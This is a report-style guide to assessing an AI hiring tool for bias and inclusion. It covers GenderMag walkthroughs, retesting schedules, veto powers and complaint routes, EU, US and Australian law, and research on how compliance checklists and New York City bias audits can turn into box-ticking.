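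GenderMag describes users by five traits: their motivation for using technology, attitude to risk, confidence with computers, way of processing information and way of learning. Its cautious user, "Abi", is less confident than others and reads everything before acting. "Tim", who likes to experiment, has the opposite traits. Earlier research found that women tend to have more of Abi's traits than men. A product that suits both Abi and Tim should also suit the people in between.

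All three teams chose Abi. They asked the questions about each action and also whether Abi would have the goal the product assumed. They answered yes, no or maybe, and gave reasons. Anderson and colleagues counted a "no" or "maybe" as an AI inclusivity bug if it concerned the AI's information and the team linked it to one of Abi's traits.

| Problem for the user | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot interpret the AI's output | 27 | 14 |
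| Sees no reason to look at it | 19 | 10 |
| Does not know what to do next | 12 | 8 |
| Cannot connect the output to the input | 9 | 7 |
| Needs more detail | 9 | 4 |
| Cannot tell what has changed | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 83 | 47 |

For instance, an irrigation product labelled one field "OK". The team thought Abi would want more evidence and might stay to check the sensor readings instead of moving on to a field that needed water. A recruiter who sees only the number 62 beside an applicant's name could have a similar problem.

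Many of the fixes were simple, such as adding a legend to a chart, and not all of them changed a finished product. The game team sketched its changes, and the irrigation team edited a PowerPoint prototype for an AI it had not yet trained. Only the frost-warning team, which made eight of the 47 fixes, programmed its changes directly into software that people were already using.

The game team later helped test its changes with 69 people who had no formal AI background. Half used the original version and half the revised one. Those with the revised version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, but were not significantly better at predicting its next move. The researchers report a 45% improvement in gender equity on the measure of understanding.

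In the first five sessions, none of the teams considered what would happen if Abi did not believe the AI. The researchers then tried a version of GenderMag in which teams considered both a user who believes the output and one who doubts it. The frost-warning team realised that its product gave a doubtful user nothing to do. "The assumption is that you believe me", one member said. Someone assessing the hiring tool could ask what a recruiter can do after seeing a score that looks wrong.

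Anderson and colleagues consider the new version more effective for AI products, but the evidence for this is thin. Two teams used it for one session each and found 17 bugs between them. The game team found eight, compared with 25 in an earlier session with the original method. The new version uncovered a different kind of problem, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the teams' growing experience.

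The study's 83 bugs are the teams' predictions about a fictional user, and the researchers tested only one of the three products with real people. The teams had 13 members in total, all volunteers, and researchers joined their bug-finding sessions. No team considered Tim, and no comparison group used an ordinary usability review. The traits don't cover disability, language or ethnicity. The method is an inexpensive way to find possible barriers before inviting people to test a product, but it can't replace those tests.

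### When to repeat the tests

Shams and colleagues warn that measures against bias often become less effective as real-world data change. CSIRO recommends periodic checks of how a team identifies bias. The employer doesn't have to repeat every test each time, as long as it matches the tests to the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New cut-off score | Selection and error rates, which an analyst can recalculate from stored scores |
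| New model, training data or prompt, including a supplier's update | All tests of the scoring, starting with paired tests because they need no new applicants |
| New type of job, country or language | Error rates based on new reviews, and language tests |
| Redesigned form or recruiters' screen | Accessibility tests and a GenderMag session |
| Different mix of applicants | Selection and error rates |
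| Several similar complaints | A paired test of the suspected cause |

Regular tests are also necessary, because applicants can change even when the tool does not. Buscemi and colleagues' tests include drift detection, which monitors changes in the data a system receives. Quarterly selection rates for group B would be hard to interpret, however. About 100 members apply each quarter, so a rate of 21% has a margin of error of eight percentage points. A running total for the past 12 months would reduce the margin to four points. The analyst should start a new total whenever the tool changes, because old results could hide a new fault.

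The employer should also run every version of the tool on the same set of test applications. If the scores change, the cause must be the tool or its random variation, not a different group of applicants. The engineers should not see this set, since they could adjust the tool to pass it without improving how it treats other applicants.

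## Assessing oversight and accountability

Suppose the employer's analyst reports that the hiring tool misses deserving applicants more often in group B than in group A. The assessor needs to know who receives this report, whether that person can stop the tool, and what the employer will do for people the tool has already rejected.

Zowghi and da Rimini identify confusion over responsibility as one reason AI projects neglect diversity and inclusion. Their guidelines don't fully resolve it. One calls for a project owner who builds in accountability for harm, while another makes a board accountable for reducing bias. An organisation can have both, but the employer should still make one named person accountable for the gap between the groups. That person needs a budget and some control over the release date.

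### Who can stop the tool

The chapter advises stakeholders to consider vetoing a deployment if they foresee unintended consequences. This advice is hard to apply as written. The chapter's list of stakeholders includes users, project staff, regulators, industry and everyone the system affects, and almost any of them could foresee some unintended consequence of a hiring tool. The guideline also doesn't specify whether the organisation has to obey a veto.

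The plan should name the veto holders and say on what grounds they can stop the tool and for how long. Many people can safely have the power to delay a release for a few weeks, because a mistaken delay usually does little harm, but fewer should be able to cancel it. Someone also needs the power to suspend the tool after release, when most of the evidence about real applicants arrives.

The earliest chance to stop an AI project is before anyone builds or buys the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises US state governments to ask first whether to use AI at all, and criticises leaders who go straight to asking how to use it. An assessor can check whether an employer considered the same question by asking who compared an AI recruitment tool with hiring more recruiters, and what they concluded.

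People are more likely to use a veto if the organisation can manage without the system. The employer receives about 38 applications a week. At ten minutes each, reading them by hand would take a recruiter about six and a half hours. If the employer has set aside that time, it can suspend the tool the same afternoon. Otherwise, suspending the tool would mean halting hiring, and the veto holder will probably hesitate.

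After a failed check, the employer should also review past rejections. If the tool undervalued foreign qualifications, recruiters could reread every rejected application that lists one. This is legally safer than rereading only group B's applications, because it applies the same rule to everyone.

### Policies and records of their use

In the survey by Malik and colleagues, only 18% of respondents said their organisations had diversity and inclusion policies for AI fully in place. Even where a policy exists, the assessor needs a record of its use:

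| What to establish | A policy might say | A record that someone used it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "The head of recruitment is accountable for inclusion" | A dated decision by that person, with reasons |
| Power to stop | "The oversight board may halt a release" | A halt order and a system log showing that the release stopped |
| Complaints | "We take all concerns seriously" | The date each complaint arrived, who read it and what changed |
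| Priorities | "We address the greatest risks first" | A ranked list of risks beside the hours spent on each |
| Failed checks | "We will take appropriate action" | The failed result, the repair and a second test |

A small company with no policy but a clear record of a halted release has better evidence of oversight than a large company with a 40-page policy and no such record.

If there is no record because nothing has gone wrong yet, the assessor can ask for a drill in which the veto holder orders the suspension of a copy of the system and an observer times it. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks on human oversight under the EU AI Act, including whether a person can take control of a system and whether logs would reveal tampering. They class all seven as controls rather than tests, so an employer might pass them on documents alone. A drill could reveal practical problems, such as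 the tool being impossible to switch off when one engineer is away.

### Complaints

Zowghi and da Rimini want both employees and outsiders, including users, to have accessible ways to report harm and anonymous channels for raising concerns. They also want teams to share warnings with relevant stakeholders, use the feedback in updates and tell stakeholders what action the teams took.

Anonymity makes it harder to ask the person who complained a follow-up question or send them a reply. A case number solves much of this problem, because the person can use it to check for messages without giving a name. The employer should also send complaints to someone other than the manager whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

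To test the complaints route, the assessor can submit a realistic complaint, with a director's permission, and record how long it takes to reach the person who can suspend the tool. If the help desk closes it as a "technical query", the route has failed. The employer should also set a rule for urgent cases, such as passing on within two working days any report that someone cannot apply. The rule should not depend on a minimum number of complaints, because a fault that affects 12 people may produce only one or two.

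### Which risks come first

Zowghi and da Rimini want the most harmful risks to get the most resources, since they consider zero risk of bias arguably impossible. They don't provide a method for ranking risks, and the choice of method can reverse the order:

| Fault in the hiring process | People affected in a year | Effect on each person |
|---|---|---|
| Curt rejection email | 1,436 | Annoyance |
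| Tool undervalues foreign qualifications | 120 | May lose an interview |
| Form does not work with a screen reader | 12 | Cannot apply |

Ranking the faults by the number of people affected puts the email first and the form last. Ranking them by the effect on each person reverses that order, and is the better starting point for inclusion because small groups would otherwise always come last. The employer can then use the number of people affected to choose between faults of similar severity.

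The chapter suggests that policies on collecting and using biometric data may be the most effective way to reduce harm to trans people and to marginalised races, ethnicities and sexualities. A policy consisting only of "we comply with privacy law" would probably not achieve this. If the hiring tool analyses video interviews, a useful policy would state which features the tool may extract, forbid guesses about gender or ethnicity, and set a date for deleting the recordings. The assessor can then inspect the tool's output fields and look for recordings kept past that date.

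In the EU, some uses of AI are illegal even if an employer's policy permits them. The AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission interprets "workplace" in its guidelines as including recruitment. It also bans using biometric data to categorise people by inferred race, religion or sexual orientation, among other attributes.

### Who sits on an oversight body

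Zowghi and da Rimini recommend a board with broad oversight of strategic decisions and responsibility for algorithmic bias, but they do not say who should sit on it. They also advise identifying an organisation's main decision-makers, because a narrow group at the top can reflect systemic bias and limited viewpoints.

For the hiring tool, a board of seven might include a director who controls the budget, an engineer from another team, an employment lawyer, a recruiter, an independent statistician and two outsiders. The outsiders could be a former applicant and someone from a disability organisation. The team that built the tool should present evidence to the board but not vote on its own work.

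The board's powers depend on its rules as well as its make-up. If stopping the tool takes four of the seven votes, the two outsiders can't do so alone. If any two members can delay a release for 30 days, the outsiders can at least force an investigation. If the board is purely advisory, the employer can ignore even a unanimous vote. Conversely, a board of three executives from similar backgrounds might have full power to stop the tool but never hear from anyone it harms.

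An assessor should score membership and power separately. Evidence of membership includes who attended and who could read the papers in an accessible format. Evidence of power includes whether members saw the test results before release, whether they could add items to the agenda, and whether they ever led the employer to do something it had not planned.

Zowghi and da Rimini suggest eight points for regular risk reviews, including whose perspectives were over- or under-represented. Only one of the eight covers what measures people took in response to a problem, so a board that uses the list should add the results of past decisions.

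### The law in the European Union

An employer that builds its own hiring tool is both a "provider", or developer, and a "deployer", or user, under the AI Act. One that buys a tool is usually only a deployer. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, which brings duties on both:

| Subject | Main duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Set out the responsibilities of managers and staff in writing | Provider |
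| Testing and records | Have procedures for tests before, during and after development, and keep records | Provider |
| Bias | Examine data for bias likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and act on it | Provider |
| Oversight | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer |
| Suspension | Stop using a system if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | Deployer |
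| Information | Tell applicants that the employer is using the system | Deployer |

The first two duties come from the European Commission's *Article 17* page, which adds that they should be proportionate to the provider's size. The Commission's *Article 10* page covers bias, and its *Article 26* page covers deployers. The word "authority" in Article 26 matters most for assessing governance. A recruiter who can override one score but cannot get the tool suspended has only part of the authority needed to deal with a serious fault.

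None of these duties applies to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the duties for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The law firm White & Case warns in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work companies must do.

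The Act also requires some organizations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and to include plans for internal governance and complaints. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. A public hospital that used the hiring tool would need to do this assessment, but most private employers would not.

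People affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not this right to an explanation, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can rely on the right before December 2027. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

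Article 95 of the EU AI Act provides for voluntary codes on diverse teams and inclusive design, which should have clear objectives and performance indicators. The authorities must help organisations draw up these codes, and a single employer can write its own. Recital 165 mentions gender balance in development teams and the involvement of trade unions and civil society. If an employer says it follows a code, the assessor should ask who wrote it and what results the indicators show.

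### The law in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319* (2025) on "woke AI" in the federal government. According to *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. National security systems can be exempt.

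The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Mondaq. In December 2025, the budget office issued its memorandum, telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to get enough documentation from vendors to judge compliance.

The order does not cover a private employer's own hiring tool, but a company that sells the underlying model to a federal agency has to comply. Measuring error rates by group does not encode a judgement in a model's output, so the order does not appear to forbid it. Changing the model to produce a preferred racial balance would be much harder to defend.

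The administration has also moved against disparate-impact liability, or liability for unintended unequal results. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority. In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, and the EEOC made plans to rescind them.

Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, replied in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor federal agencies can change state law or laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it signals that employers in these states could still face action over a tool with unjustified unequal effects.

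An unequal effect is not automatically illegal. The state Attorneys General note that the specific needs of a business may justify one, but they object to unnecessary harm when less harmful options exist. An employer should therefore record the alternatives it tested. The guidance also recommends collecting data and engaging the public to keep practices fair.

Guideline H8 in the 2023 chapter recommends monitoring diversity targets for employment. A US employer that chose an engineer because of race or sex to meet such a target could face a claim of intentional discrimination. Advertising a job more widely or removing an irrelevant degree requirement carries much less legal risk.

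### The law in Australia

Australia has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws, so a private employer's strongest obligations come from discrimination, privacy and employment law. The National AI Centre's voluntary *Guidance for AI Adoption*, published in October 2025, sets out six practices. The first is deciding who is accountable, and others include assessing impacts, testing systems and keeping people in control.

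Federal agencies have stricter rules. The second version of the government's policy on responsible AI use took effect in December 2025 and phases in a requirement that agencies assess the impact of certain uses. Agencies must also name someone accountable for each of these uses. The government's fairness questions suit this kind of assessment, and private employers can use them too.

The three legal positions compare as follows:

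| Place | Required | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Compliance with discrimination law now, and bias checks and oversight of high-risk systems later | Diverse teams, inclusive design and stakeholder involvement | None of these |
| United States | Compliance with federal and state discrimination law | Data collection and public engagement, by the 14 attorneys general | Disparate-impact claims and "DEI" in models that federal agencies buy, by the administration |
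| Australia | Compliance with discrimination law, and impact assessments for certain federal uses | Named responsibility, impact assessment and testing in business | None of these |

### The dispute over diversity requirements

In a 2025 order, the Trump administration argues that people need accurate answers from AI and that building social agendas into models distorts those answers. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies", and cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in generated images. On employment, the administration holds that the law should protect individuals from intentional discrimination, and that liability for unequal group results pushes employers to base decisions on race.

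Supporters of diversity requirements argue that a rule can shut people out without anyone intending it, and that a system trained on past decisions can repeat old discrimination. Zowghi and da Rimini describe varied experience within a team as "a critical risk mitigant", because it broadens how designers see a problem. They also want affected people to take part in decisions about systems that may harm them. The state attorneys general say that removing barriers to opportunity benefits everyone, and reject the idea that one group gains at another's expense.

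Evidence can settle part of this dispute. The historical images were inaccurate, and supporters of diversity should also count them as a failure. But the images have little bearing on a tool that overlooks qualified applicants. The studies of development teams do not show that diverse teams reliably build less biased systems, so a requirement based on that claim is weakly justified.

Other parts are about values. People can agree that a tool shortlists one group less often and that nobody intended it, but disagree about whether the employer owes that group a remedy. Better measurement would not resolve that disagreement.

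### Which checks depend on a commitment to diversity

Many of the checks in an assessment do not require the employer to take a side:

| Check | Case based on accuracy | Case based on discrimination law | Does it need a commitment to diversity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Shows whose abilities the tool misjudges | Can reveal unequal treatment or effects | No |
| Selection rates by group | Shows where to look for errors | Strong where the law covers unintended effects | No |
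| Representative training data | Helps the tool judge everyone who applies | Can reduce the risk of illegal bias | No |
| Screen-reader test | Prevents the loss of able applicants | Strong under disability law | No |
| Complaints and power to suspend | Finds and stops faults | Limits continuing harm | No |
| Consulting affected people | Finds faults that staff miss | Can reveal barriers and alternatives | Only if they should have a say regardless of faults |
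| Targets for team diversity | Weak evidence of better systems | May itself create legal risk | Yes |

Error rates have the broadest justification, because even a manager who opposes every diversity programme has a reason to reduce them. If the tool misses 37 of 100 deserving applicants in group B, the employer loses 37 people its own recruiters would have wanted to interview. How to fix the tool may be more contentious. Teaching it to recognise foreign qualifications makes it more accurate for everyone who has them, whereas a lower cut-off for group B treats applicants differently because of their group.

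The AI Act makes bias checks compulsory for high-risk systems but leaves team diversity to voluntary codes. An assessor can make the same distinction by reporting bias checks and team diversity under separate headings, so that readers who reject the case for diverse teams have no grounds for dismissing the error rates.

Consultation is harder to classify because employers do it for different reasons. An employer that consults disabled applicants only to find faults in a hiring tool could reasonably stop once several rounds of testing reveal nothing new. An employer that believes people should have a say in systems used to judge them would keep consulting applicants, and would also ask them whether it should use the tool at all.

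## How a completed checklist can mislead

Suppose the employer answers 100 questions about its hiring tool and says yes to 90. Some answers may be wrong because someone guessed or misread the question. Others may be correct but have had no effect on the tool, because the team filled in the form after finishing the work. Box-ticking, or completing a checklist without doing or examining the work it covers, can cause both problems. An assessor therefore needs to know how far to trust the individual answers, even when no total score hides a failing pillar.

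The trial of the inclusivity question bank can't show whether a completed checklist can mislead, because its respondents were simulated personas. The evidence comes from other checklists and from a New York City law requiring bias audits.

### Checklists for research papers

Researchers who submit papers to EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing, must complete the Responsible NLP Checklist. It asks about the limits and risks of their work, their data and experiments, any people who took part and any use of AI assistants. EMNLP published the checklists of papers it accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyses 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers.

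The checklist has five broad questions and 18 detailed ones. For each detailed question, authors should cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer yes and explain why if they answer no, but they don't have to explain an answer of "not applicable".

| Finding | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|
| 44.9% of explanations for "no" answers were poor | The explanation had ten words or fewer, or was empty |
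| 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work | They did not report discussing any potential risks |
| 6% of checklists contained contradictions, according to the paper's summary | The author rejected a broad question but said yes to a detailed one under it |

The first figure measures length rather than quality. Of 2,074 explanations in the main track, 721 were short and only 213, about 10%, were empty. One of the paper's example explanations, that the authors used existing material under its original licence, is eight words long and would count as poor. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a short answer can be adequate.

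The 53% figure also needs careful interpretation. Authors answered no to the question about risks for only 223 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 12%. Most of the rest of the 53% therefore seem to have chosen "not applicable", the one answer they didn't have to explain. Some theoretical papers may carry very little risk, but it is hard to believe this is true of half the field.

Contradictory answers are the clearest evidence of carelessness. For instance, an author might say that a study involved no human participants and also that an ethics board had approved the work with them. Such contradictions are probably more common than the summary suggests. The detailed results list them in 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of papers in a second track for narrower contributions.

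Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether "yes" answers were true, but they found that some authors who claimed to have discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations. In 132 checklists, authors cited each section more than four times on average, and the worst had over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Authors may also have a reason to answer "yes". An earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, although better papers may have had more to say yes about.

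A checklist for research papers is only partly like one for products. In both cases, busy people answer questions about their own work on a form someone else wrote, and they may gain little by honestly answering no. But a paper has no customers, while the employer has recruiters, lawyers and applicants who could contradict its answers. The employer also risks lawsuits, which might make it more careful or just more guarded. The study had no comparison group of authors without a checklist, so it can't show whether the form improved anyone's research.

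An assessor can still run the same checks on the employer's answers. If the employer says its tool uses no biometric data, but also that it deletes facial images after 30 days, one of the answers is wrong. If 60 answers cite the same four documents, the assessor should look up a few of the cited pages. The assessor should also check "not applicable" answers if there are many of them, especially if they cluster around the questions most likely to reveal a problem.

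### Honest mistakes in self-assessment

People can also misjudge their own systems even when they try to answer correctly. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of a large company classified AI systems under the EU AI Act. The employees answered a series of questions in a web tool, which assigned each system a risk level, from low to unacceptable, or placed it outside the Act.

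The researchers watched the first 11 people classify systems from their own projects. Several misread the question about banned uses of AI. They considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it. Others struggled with "safety component", a term that the Act and EU machinery law define differently. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that someone who knows the machinery law definition could misclassify a system without noticing.

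Ten of the 11 later gave feedback. Half agreed they felt confident using the tool on their own. Only a quarter agreed that the wording made questions difficult, perhaps because the researchers had been there to clarify it. The other 67 people then used an improved version alone. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, but only six opened an expert's contact details.

The study examined how people reached a classification rather than how often they were right, so it can't provide an error rate for other self-assessments. It also involved only one company and a complicated law. But it shows why "I had no difficulty" is weak evidence of a correct answer, since a person who has misread a question may find it easy.

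An assessor can spot misleading answers by asking respondents what they took a question to mean and what would have made them give the opposite answer. Suppose a data engineer says that a hiring tool's training records reflect the people who apply. If the engineer compared the records with past applicants, 8% of whom were in group B, the answer is an honest mistake, because group B now makes up 20% of applicants.

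### When two assessors disagree

A second assessor can show how much the answers depend on the person giving them. Suppose two assessors each review the employer's evidence for 100 questions and each decide that 75 deserve a yes. They would both report a score of 75%, but their answers could look like this:

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 60 | 15 |
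| First assessor: no | 15 | 10 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 questions, but two people who each said yes to 75 questions at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average. They would both say yes 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both say no 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25).

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people exceed this chance agreement, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

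κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.20 is poor. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.72 between two researchers who coded interview transcripts, and describes this as substantial agreement. In the table, at least one assessor found a failure on 40 questions, but both found it on only ten. An employer that hired just one of them would get a list of 25 failures, 15 of which the other assessor would not count as failures.

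Kappa can mislead too. If each assessor said yes to 95 questions and they agreed on 92, kappa would be only 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. The assessors should therefore publish the full table and discuss each disagreement. If most disagreements concern the same few questions, the wording or the standard of evidence is probably at fault. High agreement doesn't prove the answers are right, since both assessors may have trusted the same inaccurate document.

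### When bias audits became law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes bias audits compulsory for automated hiring and promotion tools. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given certain notices to candidates or employees. The city has applied the law since July 2023.

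In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool that the law covers, so the lack of audit reports from about 95% of them doesn't show that those employers broke the law. A missing audit could mean that an employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

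Employers have wide discretion to decide that they are exempt from the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this discretion as "unfettered" and reports that employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a person's.

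Suppose the hiring tool were used in New York. Recruiters see only the applicants with the highest scores, so the law probably applies. The employer could instead show recruiters all applicants, sorted by score, and say that the score is one factor among several. If recruiters rarely looked past the first page, applicants would be treated much as before, but the employer could decide it no longer needed an audit.

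This discretion also affects which results the public sees. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported selection-rate ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. An employer with a worse result could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or concluding that the law didn't apply, so the published audits may overrepresent favorable results.

Employers that do commission an audit leave many choices to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, these include how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify problems with data reliability and the range of groups that audits include. Their company makes software for these audits, so it has a commercial interest. The law requires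 calculations only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can comply without testing for age or disability.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Among 32 companies, the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A statement about the audit on 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose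 their use of AI or post an audit.

The city promised improvements, and enforcement now looks likely to become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) also describes the city as building a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers. Even with more staff, though, the agency still has to find the employers that declared themselves exempt. The city has a similar problem with its own AI. According to City & State (2026), a state report criticised it for relying on its agencies to report their own tools.

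Before reading any audit, an assessor should examine how the employer decided which hiring tools to include. The employer should list every tool it uses in hiring and, for each one it considers exempt, give the reason and name the person who decided. The assessor can compare this list with software invoices and ask recruiters which programs they use on a normal day.

### When checklists help

Pilots and surgeons used checklists long before AI developers did, with mixed results. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how misuse of checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped or grouped together items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. Surgeons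 initially refused to use checklists.

Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the people involved have met and discussed possible risks. Madaio and colleagues consider this a better model for AI, because teams may not know the risks in advance and people disagree about what fairness means. They object to lists of yes-or-no questions because these turn difficult choices into a "deceptively simple compliance process".

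To find out what would work better, the researchers interviewed and held workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They drafted a fairness checklist covering six stages, from first idea to updates after launch. Workshop participants suggested changes on sticky notes and used coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams.

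The practitioners said that work on fairness often depended on a few passionate individuals. They thought a checklist could support these people and make the work more formal, but only if it fitted a team's existing routine and the organisation's culture supported it. This is good evidence of what practitioners wanted in 2020, but it doesn't show that their checklist made any product fairer. An assessor could use the coloured dots too, asking the employer's engineers to mark the hardest questions before they answer. The assessor could then start by checking any confident yes to a question that everyone marked as difficult.

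### What later research adds

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy, safety and accessibility. The review found progress. In early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often improvised. Studies since 2023 describe established procedures and specialist jobs, and some companies now count good documentation in performance reviews.

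At first, teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners adapt a general checklist that is too vague for their product. Deng and colleagues report from that study that by 2024, data scientists and product managers were rewriting the items and building them into their own tools.

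More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies still give diversity and inclusion work less priority than other AI development, and more than 120 find that practitioners lack expertise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to argue that a model was fair. An assessor can detect this by asking who chose the metrics, when and why.

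Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation creates committees, forms and reviews that leave its decisions unchanged. They cite legal research on how companies responded to discrimination law by building up their human resources departments. Courts treated the new procedures as evidence of good faith, even where little else had changed. For the hiring tool, the test is whether any answer on the checklist ever delayed a release, changed the model or cost the employer money.

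The review offers much more evidence on how people experience these practices than on whether they work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Most participants were in Western countries, and few studies covered generative AI. Two of the review's authors also helped write the 2020 checklist study, and all of them have published research that met the review's criteria, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier work.

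### Staff who think it does not concern them

Many studies of responsible AI attract volunteers who already care about it. To learn about everyone else, Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation and interviewed some of the staff. A dedicated team supplied templates, training and coaching, but most data scientists did the minimum. One skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation, and another immediately told the researchers that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". One team completed its forms afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

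The researchers studied one organisation and saw only its meetings and working sessions, but an assessor can look for signs of the behaviour. A form's edit history might show that one person entered 40 answers in 20 minutes, or that the first entry came after the release.

The researchers then tried to interest such people with short stories about how their own systems could cause harm. In one, software for scheduling lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and postpones its repairs. A disabled employee who depends on that lift is then trapped inside.

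In the test, 29 practitioners used part of Microsoft's responsible AI template to list possible harms from their own projects. They did one task without stories, then a second with them. Some saw ordinary stories from a single request to a language model, while others saw stories that a longer process had made more surprising, concrete and severe.

| Stories in the second task | Time on first task | Time on second task | New categories of harm in second task |
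|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 per person |
| Surprising and severe | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 per person |

The difference is large for a change that takes so little effort, and it suggests that people can put very different amounts of thought into the same form. But more time does not necessarily mean better judgement, and a dramatic story could draw attention away from a more common harm. Everyone also did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second attempt. Two months later, the researchers contacted 25 people, and nine replied. The six who had seen the surprising stories described changes such as stricter checks on data, but people who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply.

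An employer could apply the idea by opening each part of its checklist with a description of a realistic failure. Before answering questions about the application form, for example, the team could read about a blind applicant who spends 70 minutes filling it in and loses all their answers when the page expires.

### The case for checklists

A checklist can still help the employer. A team that has to answer a question about screen readers may discuss them for the first time, and an engineer who was already worried has a reason to raise the subject. Madaio and colleagues note that medical checklists can help people speak up when they would otherwise feel unable to.

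Putting a name and a deadline beside each question on a checklist also makes someone responsible for the work, which a statement like "We care about accessibility" does not. If a committed employee leaves, the next person can see what remains to be done.

Finally, completing a checklist leaves a record that others can examine. Jinnath and Zhao could find contradictions only because authors had written down their answers and the conference had published them. An employer that never answers a question about group B can't be caught giving a false answer, but not answering doesn't make its applicants any safer.

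### Countermeasures to box-ticking

Few controlled experiments have tested countermeasures to box-ticking, so nobody knows how much any of them reduces it. The evidence for the five below comes from failures that researchers and auditors have already found.

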